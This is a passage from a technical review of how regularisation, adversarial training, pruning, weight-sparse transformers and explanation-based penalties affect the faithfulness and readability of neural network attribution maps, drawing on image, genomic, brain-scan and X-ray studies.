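McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to identify which of seven tasks, such as a language or memory task, a person was doing during a brain scan. The scans came from 965 people and recorded activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels. To reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, McClure and colleagues updated the weights and the adversarial changes to the scans in the same passes. They limited the Euclidean size of these changes to the equivalent of a tenth of a standard deviation per voxel.

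They compared each saliency map with two reference maps. The first was the person's activity during the task mined by subtracting that person's average over all tasks, which shows where the task differs from the others. The second was the difference in activity between two tasks, which they compared with the gradient for the task the person was not doing. On both criteria, the adversarially trained convolutional network scored significantly higher than every other combination of network and method, including SmoothGrad, gradient times input and training with random noise. Its test accuracy was 98.07 per cent, not significantly different from the 98.39 per cent of the same network with standard training.

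This is useful evidence, because the gain did not depend on a less accurate classifier or on photographs. But the reference maps come from the data, not the network. They record where the tasks differ, and a network could reach 98 per cent accuracy by using a small part of those differences. A simple classifier that compares each scan with the average for each class matched the first reference best on synthetic scans in which every person had the same pattern of activity, but worst on real scans. A high score therefore means that the map shows what distinguishes the tasks in the data, which is what a neuroscientist usually wants to know, but it is only indirect evidence that the map is faithful to the network.

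### Sparsity, stability and accuracy

The drawbacks are larger for photographs. Bhusal and colleagues compared standard training, adversarial training with a pixel budget, and adversarial training with an extra smoothing block. The block blurs each feature map after the first convolutional or residual stage, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights and adds the result to the original maps. It is meant to remove abrupt variations within the network that would otherwise reach the gradient.

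They measured stability in two ways. Input-side stability is the similarity, by SSIM, of maps before and after adding noise that leaves the predicted class unchanged. Output-side stability relates the change in the map to the change in the logits:

largest value, over nearby inputs x′ of the same class, of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖,

where φ is the attribution, z the vector of logits, and the division by φ(x) applies to each pixel separately. Lower values are better. The table gives results for input gradients on 1,000 images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly. The accuracies refer to the test sets.

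| Dataset | Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy (per cent) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Output-side instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (per cent) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Output-side instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | Accuracy (per cent) | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
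| | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Output-side instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets and more stable under noise. Accuracy fell by 10 points on the two sets of small images and by 25 on Imagenette, where the maps became only slightly sparser.

Bhusal and colleagues interpret the higher output-side values as a real drawback of adversarial training, since the maps can change while the logits hardly move. The score may exaggerate this drawback because its denominator is the change in the logits, which adversarial training is designed to reduce. If a map changes by 20 per cent while the logits move by 2, the ratio is 0.1. If robust training halves the first change and quarters the second, the ratio doubles to 0.2, although both the map and the output have become steadier. The score also divides each pixel's change by the pixel's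 original value, so a sparse map, with many values near zero, can score badly because of tiny changes in its background.

Smoothing recovered much of the lost output-side stability on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette but almost none on CIFAR-10, where the value fell only from 2.55 to 2.54. A median filter did better on Imagenette, bringing the value down to 2.55, below that of the standard network. A mean filter made the value on CIFAR-10 slightly worse. Smoothing further improved stability under noise, most clearly on Imagenette.

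The robust networks did modestly better in deletion tests on CIFAR-10. The ROAD score, which is higher when deleting the top-ranked pixels does more damage, rose from 0.20 to 0.23 for input gradients and from 0.42 to 0.49 for Integrated Gradients. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell slightly for both methods. The comparison did not include a random pixel ranking for each network as a control.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed input gradient maps of 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without saying which network had produced each map. The students rated from 1 to 5 how far each map gave enough information to understand the decision. The averages were 2.08 for the standard network, 2.99 for the adversarially trained one and 3.33 for the version with smoothing. When they chose the most comprehensible of three maps side by side, 58 per cent picked the version with smoothing,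 27 per cent the adversarially trained network and 15 per cent the standard one.

These answers measure plausibility. The students also rated whether the map made them trust the classification, and the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. They had the least trust in the network that was most accurate on unaltered images.

### A clearer map of a different network

Adversarial training produces a different network, so its clearer map cannot explain the standard network's predictions. On CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues' standard network kept only 4.8 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 54.3 per cent for the adversarially trained one. The standard network's output therefore depends on slight, scattered pixel changes that look meaningless to people. Its grainy gradient accurately reflects that dependence, and replacing it with a robust network's map would hide how the network in use behaves.

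On BlockMNIST, both kinds of network based their predictions on the digit. The robust network's map therefore happened to show what determined the standard network's predictions, even though the standard network's own gradient did not. The experimenters could establish that the standard network relied on the digit only by blanking the null block in its input and checking its predictions. On photographs, the two networks' accuracy can differ by 10 to 25 percentage points, so it isn't safe to assume that they use the same evidence.

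Anyone who wants to use the clearer map as an explanation also has to use the robust network for the predictions and accept its accuracy. The loss of accuracy depends on the task and the budget. It was negligible for the brain scans, and with the smallest pixel budget on Imagenette, Gong and colleagues' network was slightly more accurate than the standard one. If the standard network must stay in use, occlusion or another method that makes larger changes to the input is a better way to find out which parts of an image the network's prediction depends on.

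## Dropout, sparse weights and pruning

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and practitioners more often regularise a network with dropout, a penalty on its weights, or pruning, which deletes weights after training. When several features carry the same information, all three methods affect how much the network relies on each one, and so change the attribution.

### Two identical features

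Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the data and a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ must return their common value. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly.

An L2 penalty, the usual form of weight decay, adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. That sum is 1 for the weights (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), the lowest possible value, so L2 splits the weight equally. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute values, which is 1 for every split without negative weights, so the split depends on the initial weights and the optimiser. L1 is known for selecting few features, but it does this only when they differ. For example, if x₂ is always 0.8x₁, L1 puts all the weight on x₁, as the pixel budget did in the previous section.

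Dropout switches each feature off with probability p during training and multiplies the remaining ones by 1/(1 − p) to compensate. Take p = ½ and the input (1, 1). With the weights (1, 0), the output is either 0 or 2, so the squared error is always 1. With (0.5, 0.5), the output is 0, 1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the average squared error is 0.5. For a linear function, dropout adds

p/(1 − p) × Σᵢ wᵢ²xᵢ²

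to the expected squared error. This is an L2 penalty that weighs more heavily on large features, and it also favours equal shares.

Pruning usually removes the smallest weights. If training ends with the weights (0.6, 0.4), removing half of them leaves (0.6, 0), and retraining then raises the first weight to 1. Pruning therefore undoes the sharing that L2 and dropout encourage.

Gradient times input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all equal the weights at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The attribution is therefore (0.5, 0.5) for the function that shares weight between the two features and (1, 0) for the pruned one. Deleting the top-ranked feature lowers the output from 1 to 0.5 for the sharing function and from 1 to 0 for the pruned one. A deletion test would therefore give the pruned function's attribution the better score, although each attribution is exactly right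 for its own function.

In a deep network, the penalties apply to the weights of every layer rather than to the slopes of the whole function. Suppose both features feed one hidden neuron with its own outgoing weight. The smallest sum of squared weights that fits the data is 1.41 if the neuron uses both features equally and 2 if it uses only one, so L2 still favours sharing. If each feature has its own neuron, the smallest sum is 2 for every split, so L2, like L1, favours no split over another. Dropout usually acts on hidden units near the output, where it spreads the network's reliance across those units but not necessarily across the inputs.

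### Two deletion tests that moved in opposite directions

Löffler, Lai and colleagues (*Don't Get Me Wrong*, 2022) measured how dropout, L1 and L2 affect attributions for time series. They trained a convolutional network on FordA and FordB, which record one quantity over time, and on NATOPS, which records several at once. The settings included a dropout rate of 0.2, L2 strengths of 0.01 and 0.03, and an L1 strength of 0.05. They compared each regularised network with an unregularised one, using nine attribution methods and two seeds.

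They used two deletion tests, which both replace values with the average of the data. Temporal Importance replaces single time points in order of their scores, up to 20 per cent of the input. Temporal Subsequences replaces one unbroken stretch around the highest-scoring point. A little dropout gave better Temporal Importance scores than either the L1 or L2 penalty on all three datasets, even where accuracy was nearly the same. The penalties did better than dropout on Temporal Subsequences, where L1 raised the score on all three datasets and L2 raised it on FordA and FordB. An L1 strength of 0.05 was too high for FordA, and the network learned nothing.

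The result of the second test depends on how close together the important points are. If a network relies on 20 adjacent points, replacing a stretch of 20 can remove them all, but if the points are scattered, replacing a stretch of that length may remove only one. Löffler and colleagues suggest that weight penalties make the network concentrate on fewer features, which helps it on a test that favours clusters. This explanation is plausible if the remaining features are close together.

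Their explanation for dropout is less convincing. They expected a network that relies less on individual features to do better on Temporal Importance, but in the example of two identical features, spreading reliance across both made deletion less damaging. The loss of accuracy may be a simpler explanation for the low scores under strong penalties, since Löffler and colleagues observed that Temporal Importance tended to fall when accuracy fell. They had also predicted that L2 would affect both tests alike, which it did not.

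Two seeds provide very little evidence for any of this. If two runs of one recipe score 0.50 and 0.54, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the recipe's average is 0.27 to 0.77. Even if regularisation had no effect, both regularised runs would score higher than both unregularised ones one time in six. The nine attribution methods do not add independent evidence, because they are all applied to the same few networks. The agreement between datasets lends some support to the direction of the effects, but not to their size.

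### Planted signals in protein sequences

Planted features avoid the problems of deletion. In *Identifying regularization schemes that make feature attributions faithful*, Adebayo, Stanton and colleagues (2023) used sequences of 40 amino acids, labelled by whether at least six in a row belong to a particular group. Every sequence also contains a distractor, a stretch of six that mixes members of the group with other amino acids and does not affect the label. They required models to have almost perfect test accuracy and to keep the same accuracy when they removed the distractor.

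They measured precision, the share of the top-ranked positions that belong to the planted run. For a run of six, a random ranking would score about 0.15. The table shows the average precision over five convolutional networks for each of three versions of the task, which use different groups of amino acids.

| Training | Input gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.41, 0.43, 0.45 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.83 |
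| Dropout | 0.39, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.89, 0.81, 0.81 |
| Weight decay | 0.45, 0.52, 0.50 | 0.86, 0.88, 0.86 |
| Random noise added to inputs | 0.81, 0.82, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.84, 0.87 |
| Adversarial training | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 |

Dropout made the input gradient slightly worse and weight decay made it slightly better. Dropout may have failed to help because Adebayo and colleagues applied it to the last layers, where it did not penalise a steep slope at the distractor. Noise on the input penalises such slopes directly, because a steep slope turns the noise into errors. Weak settings were probably not the reason, since they tried dropout rates up to 0.75 and used the strongest setting that kept test accuracy perfect.

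Dropout and weight decay had inconsistent effects on SmoothGrad. On the first task, its precision rose from 0.44 to 0.86 with dropout and to 0.85 with weight decay, but on the other two tasks it fell with dropout and rose only a little with weight decay. Integrated Gradients scored above 0.8 under every recipe, so for these networks changing the attribution method helped more than adding dropout or weight decay.

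### Why accuracy does not identify the best explanations

People normally choose the type and strength of regularisation by accuracy on held-out data. Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, tested whether this also produces good saliency maps, using synthetic DNA sequences whose important positions were known. As in the genomic tests of activation functions, better predictions did not guarantee better maps, but there was no clear trade-off between the two. Well-tuned conventional regularisation did about as well on both measures as manifold mixup, a more elaborate technique that trains a network on blends of the hidden activations of different examples.

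The same laboratory reported a larger study in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, 2022). The team trained 390 networks to recognise sequences of 200 DNA letters that contained at least three of a set of core motifs. The networks differed in their activation functions, batch normalisation, regularisation and initial weights. For each of the 327 networks that separated the classes almost perfectly, the team divided the average attribution score at the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. This ratio varied widely and did not correlate with test performance.

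The correlation is absent partly because the selected networks all predict almost perfectly, so their performance varies little. But in practice people choose between good networks, and among these accuracy did not predict interpretability. Majdandzic and colleagues attribute this to benign overfitting, in which a network fits quirks of the training data in ways that hardly affect its predictions on new data but do affect its slopes.

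They propose a second criterion that does not require knowing the true motifs. It counts the six-letter strings at high-scoring positions and measures how far their frequencies differ from those in the sequences as a whole. Real motifs recur across sequences, unlike noise, so a large difference suggests cleaner maps. On the synthetic data, the criterion broadly agreed with the ratio. But a network that has learned only a few of the motifs can also score well, so the criterion can only supplement accuracy.

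### How much pruning helps

In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, deleted the smallest weights across all layers, reset the others to their initial values and trained the network again. They repeated this cycle to remove more weights. The method follows the lottery ticket hypothesis that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match its accuracy when trained alone from the same initial weights. Accuracy was 84.2 per cent without pruning and stayed between 83.1 and 85.6 per cent with up to 70 per cent of the weights removed.

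They measured the maps' sparsity with the Gini index and their faithfulness with ROAD, the deletion test that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours. They also extracted concepts, which are recurring patterns in the network's activations, and judged by eye whether the image patches expressing each concept belonged together.

| Measure | Best level of pruning | Effect of pruning further |
|---|---|---|
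| Sparsity of input gradients | about 10 per cent | no further gain |
| Sparsity of Integrated Gradients | about 20 per cent | no further gain |
| Faithfulness of input gradients | 20 per cent | smaller gain |
| Faithfulness of Integrated Gradients | 50 to 70 per cent | not tested |
| Coherence of concepts | up to 20 per cent | decline from 30 per cent |

On most measures, pruning stopped helping at 10 to 20 per cent. The exception is puzzling because the Integrated Gradients maps with the best faithfulness scores came from networks whose maps looked noisier. Heavily pruned networks may tolerate missing pixels less well. The comparison could not rule this out because it did not include a random pixel ranking for each network.

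The gains at 10 per cent also need a control. Every level of pruning involves retraining, and accuracy varied between levels without a trend, so some of the differences may come from retraining rather than from the missing weights. The evidence on concepts comes from a single class, parachutes. Suwal and colleagues also cite Frankle and Bau, who had earlier found that a heavily pruned ResNet-50 kept most of its recognisable concepts.

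*Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on traffic signs, pruning made saliency maps sparser and more faithful, while adversarial training often made them noisier. The finding on adversarial training conflicts with the results in the previous section. Suwal and colleagues suggest that the low resolution of the images is responsible, but the earlier results included Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are also small.

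### What hidden units respond to

An attribution scores the inputs but does not show how the network combines them. To find that out, researchers try to assign a meaning to each hidden unit. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, made this measurable for convolutional networks. They collected images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, such as colours, textures, parts and objects, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they took the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent and compared them with the regions labelled as each concept:

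score = area of overlap / area covered by either, summed over the images.

If a unit's regions cover 100 pixels, the concept covers 300 and the two overlap in 50, the score is 50/350 = 0.14. A unit counted as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04, and a layer's rating was the number of different concepts its units detected.

In their most important experiment, they applied random rotations to the 256 units of a layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones, and had the next layer reverse the rotation. The network's outputs were identical, but the number of concepts detected fell by 80 per cent. Attributions that depend only on the network's function, such as Integrated Gradients, would not change. The readability of hidden units is therefore another property that depends on training and cannot be inferred from the predictions.

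Bau and colleagues then varied the training of AlexNet, an early image classifier, on photographs of places. Without dropout, the last convolutional layer had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. With batch normalisation, the number of detectors fell considerably, although accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. Bau and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation makes it easy for training to rotate the units, with the same result as their deliberate rotation. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, and units did not become texture detectors first. Three further runs with different initial weights produced similar numbers of detectors.

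These results are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from an old architecture and apparently from one run without dropout and one with batch normalisation. ResNet-152, which uses batch normalisation throughout, had more detectors than AlexNet, though it also has many more units. Still, batch normalisation was associated with worse results both here and in the patch-deletion benchmark of Hesse and colleagues, which measured something quite different. Deeper networks, by contrast, had more detectors but lower attribution scores.

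The form of the penalty also affects hidden units. Rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). The sum of squares is 1 for both, so the L2 penalty is the same, but the sum of absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41. A penalty that encourages sparse weights therefore discourages mixtures and may keep separate concepts in separate units.

### Training with almost all weights at zero

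Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took this idea much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers to predict the next token, or piece of text, in Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections, which a person can follow.

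Researchers compared sparse language models, in which most weights are constrained to be zero, with dense models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units and connections, called a circuit, that could still perform the task when all other units were frozen at their average activation. At equal loss on the training text, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense models.

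The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than the small size of a circuit.

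Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same capability, both to train and to run. At a fixed model size, having fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce frontier models. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), sparse models still require much more computation and are still difficult to scale.

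A circuit can also be easy to read but misrepresent how the model works. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) mostly reproduced the smaller circuits, but then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this task, yet Drori found a circuit of about 30 units that performed it with more than 95 per cent accuracy. A genuine task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 units.

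In another test, the correct pronoun referred to the first of two people, who were always of opposite genders in the examples used for the search. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits from 77 successful searches were almost always wrong, because they had captured a rule that the model did not follow. Drori froze the unused units at zero instead of at their average, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. Drori blames the circuit search, not the sparse training.

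Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, noted where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "the token is import or from". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent. A weight counted as interpretable if its rule passed reliably across ten samples of new text.

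By this standard, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in a model by Gao and colleagues were interpretable. In a pair of models by Drori with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6 per cent for the sparse model and 1.5 per cent for the dense one. Sparse training thus clearly raised the share of interpretable weights, but most nonzero weights still had no short description that met the standard. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their figures as lower limits because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens.

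Ordinary training may leave more structure in single neurons than proponents of sparse weights assume. Researchers often analyse a dense model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents them using a few active features at a time. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in language models' multilayer perceptrons already give descriptions as sparse as those of autoencoders. If so, researchers can trace circuits in some existing models without retraining them, though a sparse circuit still has to pass the same tests of faithfulness.

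## Training a network on its own explanations

Dropout, weight penalties and pruning change attributions only as a side effect. A more direct approach is to compute an attribution during training and penalise the network when the attribution has an unwanted form. This can make attribution maps look much better, but it makes them weaker evidence of how the network reaches its predictions, because the network has been trained to produce them.

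### The objective and its cost

Methods of this kind minimise

average over the data of L(x, y; θ) + λ × Ω(A(x; θ)),

where L is the usual prediction loss, θ the weights and A the attribution. Ω is a function that returns a large number for unwanted attributions, and λ sets how much it counts.

If A is the input gradient, the update needs a second derivative. For example, when the neuron in f(x) = v × ReLU(wx) is active, the input gradient is vw. To shrink it, training uses its derivative with respect to w, which is v, and its derivative with respect to v, which is w. These are second derivatives of f, taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to a weight. They can be nonzero in a ReLU network even though the second derivative with respect to the input alone is zero. However, they leave out the kinks, so an update does not account for neurons that it switches on or off.

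The software stores the backward pass to the pixels and then backpropagates through it. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports that this more than doubles the memory needed for a batch. Integrated Gradients takes far more computation, since every training step needs gradients at many points along the path. Hesse and colleagues cite a thirty-fold increase in training time, but their networks without biases need only one backward pass. Rieger and colleagues instead use an attribution method called contextual decomposition, which needs only the forward pass.

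Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, estimate the integral by sampling. Their method, expected gradients, averages Integrated Gradients over baselines x′ drawn from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, with α uniform between 0 and 1.

During training they draw a single x′ and α per image, which adds one gradient calculation per step, and rely on the errors to cancel over many steps. The errors do not fully cancel, because the penalty applies to each noisy estimate rather than to their average. For example, estimates of 1 and −1 average to 0, but a penalty on their absolute values averages to 1. This may be why Hesse and colleagues found that penalties based on one sample worked less well than penalties on exact attributions.

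### Penalising regions that a person marked as irrelevant

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the best-known penalty. A person marks the features that should not matter, with mᵢ = 1 for a marked feature and 0 otherwise, and the loss gains the term

λ Σᵢ (mᵢ × ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)².

With two classes, the derivative inside the brackets is (p₂ − p₁) times the derivative of the logit difference. A shift common to both logits therefore cancels, and the penalty stays strong for confident predictions. The penalty is zero when both classes have a probability of one half, even if the network responds strongly to the marked region.

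In one test, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a corner of each MNIST digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A standard perceptron reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on the training images and 55 per cent on the test images. When the network was penalised for relying on the squares, its test accuracy was 96 per cent, the same as on ordinary MNIST.

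Another experiment used tiny images that could be classified equally well by either of two rules: whether the four corner pixels had the same colour, or whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Standard networks always learned the corner rule. Penalising the gradient at the corners made them learn the other one, which is good evidence that such a penalty can choose between functions that fit the data equally well. Changing the rule took about a thousand marked images, or 50 if every batch included some.

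Choosing λ is hard because validation data usually contain the same misleading cue, so validation accuracy does not show whether the penalty is strong enough. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction loss.

### A zero gradient with full reliance

A small gradient at the training images does not guarantee that the output ignores the marked feature. Suppose that a cue x₂ is always 0 or 1 in the data, and that the network computes

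f(x₂) = 3x₂² − 2x₂³.

The slope of the output with respect to the cue, x₂, is 6x₂ − 6x₂². This is zero when x₂ is 0 or 1, so a gradient penalty is also zero at those values. Yet the output depends only on the cue, rising from 0 to 1 as the cue does. Occlusion with a baseline of 0 would reveal this dependence.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found the same weakness in a small network trained on two features, one of them marked as irrelevant. The decision boundary ran parallel to the irrelevant feature's axis at every training point but curved between those points, and only strong weight decay straightened it. They also proved, for an idealised class of functions, that zero slopes at the training points limit a feature's influence only if the function is very smooth.

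Their alternative confines adversarial training to the marked region. They compared it with the gradient penalty on images in which half the picture was a misleading cue. The penalty left a typical gradient of 0.0023 on the cue, but this was 26 per cent of the gradient on the digit. One form of the alternative left a gradient of 6.7 on the cue, which was 5 per cent of that on the digit. The penalty had reduced the gradient on the cue partly by flattening the whole function. Test accuracy was 72.5 per cent with the penalty, 68.1 per cent with the alternative and 96.9 per cent with both.

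*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) keeps the gradient penalty but applies it to the largest gradient that can occur when the marked features change by up to a set distance. In the cubic example, a distance of 0.5 would reach the point halfway between the two cue values, where the slope is 1.5. The strictest version penalises an upper bound on that largest gradient. The table gives accuracy on the group of test images where each network did worst.

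| Training | Digits with grey squares (per cent) | Skin lesions (per cent) | Plant leaves (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22 | 52 | 53 |
| Gradient penalty at the training images | 85 | 63 | 65 |
| Heo and colleagues' combination | 88 | 71 | 76 |
| Penalty on the bound for nearby gradients | 95 | 72 | 82 |

The leaf result for the plain penalty varied by about 20 points between runs, so its place in the ranking is uncertain. Ghitu and colleagues also noticed that every method that used weight decay stayed almost as accurate when they marked fewer images but left weight decay unchanged. Weight decay may therefore account for much of the improvement that earlier work attributed to the explanation penalty. Marks that covered too large an area did the most harm, because they also suppressed useful features.

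### Preferences about the form of an attribution

Marking images takes a lot of work, and sometimes the only available knowledge is general: neighbouring pixels should matter about equally, for example, or a few medical measurements should be enough. Erion and colleagues call such preferences attribution priors. Their smoothness prior for images penalises

Σ |φᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − φᵢ,ⱼ| + |φᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − φᵢ,ⱼ|,

where φᵢ,ⱼ is the score of the pixel in row i and column j. A row of scores (0, 1, 0, 1) costs 3, while (0, 0, 1, 1) costs 1. A second prior favours similar scores for genes with related functions, and a third rewards sparsity, measured by the Gini index.

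On CIFAR-10, the smoothness prior gave visibly smoother maps and more than doubled accuracy under strong random noise. The same penalty on plain input gradients did not achieve this. Accuracy on clean images fell from 93 to 85 per cent. When Erion and colleagues limited this fall to at most one percentage point, the gain in robustness was smaller but still significant. Measuring accuracy on noisy images involves no attribution, so the gain is independent evidence that the network's function had changed, but it does not show that the smoother maps mark the right pixels.

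The gene and medical priors also improved predictions, probably because they supplied real knowledge about the task. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) takes a related approach to text, training a classifier to match its Integrated Gradients to word scores from an outside source.

### Saliency-guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, need neither marks nor a preferred form. At each step, their procedure

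- computes the input gradient and ranks the features by it;
- replaces the k lowest-ranked features, in images with random values;
- updates the weights to reduce the prediction loss plus λ times the difference between the output probabilities for the original and altered inputs.

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the two sets of probabilities. The update treats the ranking as fixed, so it needs no second derivative. On CIFAR-10, a pass through the data still took 75 seconds instead of 24, and the memory requirement doubled.

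The maps became sparser, and on MNIST, deleting the top-ranked pixels lowered accuracy faster than it did for a standard network. On synthetic time series with known important positions, the average precision of a convolutional network's input gradients rose from 0.106 above a random ranking to 0.168 above it. For a transformer's Integrated Gradients, the margin over random fell from 0.061 to 0.044.

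Some of the other evidence is partly circular. For text, Ismail and colleagues measured how far the predicted probability fell when only the top-ranked words remained. On film reviews, the procedure reduced the drop from 0.042 to 0.013. But it trains the network to give the same output without its low-ranked features, so the network should do well on this test even if the ranking has not improved.

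The method also cannot distinguish a good cue from a bad one. If a network relies on a grey square in the corner, the square has a large gradient and survives the masking, so training strengthens that reliance. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) similarly warns that methods without human annotation can settle on regions that have no meaning for the task.

### When the cue is reversed

Most explanation penalties are ultimately meant to change what the network relies on. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether they do by reversing the unwanted cue between the training and test data. In one task, using chest X-rays, 90 per cent of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one of two image collections, and in the test data 90 per cent came from the other. In a second task, the cue for pneumonia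 was the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

The table gives averages over ten networks. AUC is the probability that a sick patient scores higher than a healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a network that follows the reversed cue can score below that. Overlap is the area shared by the relevant region and the top-ranked pixels of the input gradient, divided by the total area the two cover together.

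| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Penalty on the gradient of the logit difference | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Similar hidden activations with and without the surroundings | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Surroundings shuffled in every training image | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

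For pneumonia, the network with the best maps predicted no better than chance, and the network with the best predictions had less overlap than the standard one. On synthetic images, where the cue was a box in a corner, networks with better maps also generalised better. The results probably differ because a box is in one place, whereas two hospitals' images can differ in contrast or texture everywhere, including inside the lungs. A network can then keep using the cue even when its map falls entirely on the lungs.

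When the training data contained no misleading correlation, most of these methods left AUC unchanged or lowered it. The method based on hidden activations, for example, lowered AUC from 0.76 to 0.60 on pneumonia.

Results on skin cancer are also mixed. About half of the benign lesions in a common dataset have a coloured patch beside them, and no malignant ones do. On test images without patches, Rieger and colleagues found that Ross and colleagues' penalty lowered AUC from 0.87 to 0.75, though memory limits had prevented them from tuning it properly. Contextual decomposition raised AUC to 0.89, but leaving out the training images with patches gave 0.88. In Heo and colleagues' experiments, a gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 56 to 67 per cent and lowered it on malignant ones from 80 to 63 per cent.

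### Better maps without better behaviour

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three cues that indicated the type of clothing: a coloured square, the kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. In the test images, the cue was random. They trained some networks with a penalty for attribution outside the clothing or a reward for attribution that matched its outline. They trained others on the original images and on copies that showed only the clothing.

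For a ResNet-18, the attribution penalties raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The clothing-only images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the attribution maps less. They helped least against the tint, which also colours the clothing. A pretrained vision transformer showed the same pattern.

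The maps improved most clearly for gradient-based attribution methods, which the penalties had used in training, and less for occlusion, LIME and Shapley values. If the networks had stopped using the cue, all these methods should have shown the change. One network trained with all the techniques together relied less on the coloured square, was more accurate and had better maps, but its maps did worse in a deletion test. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it had shifted the network's behaviour.

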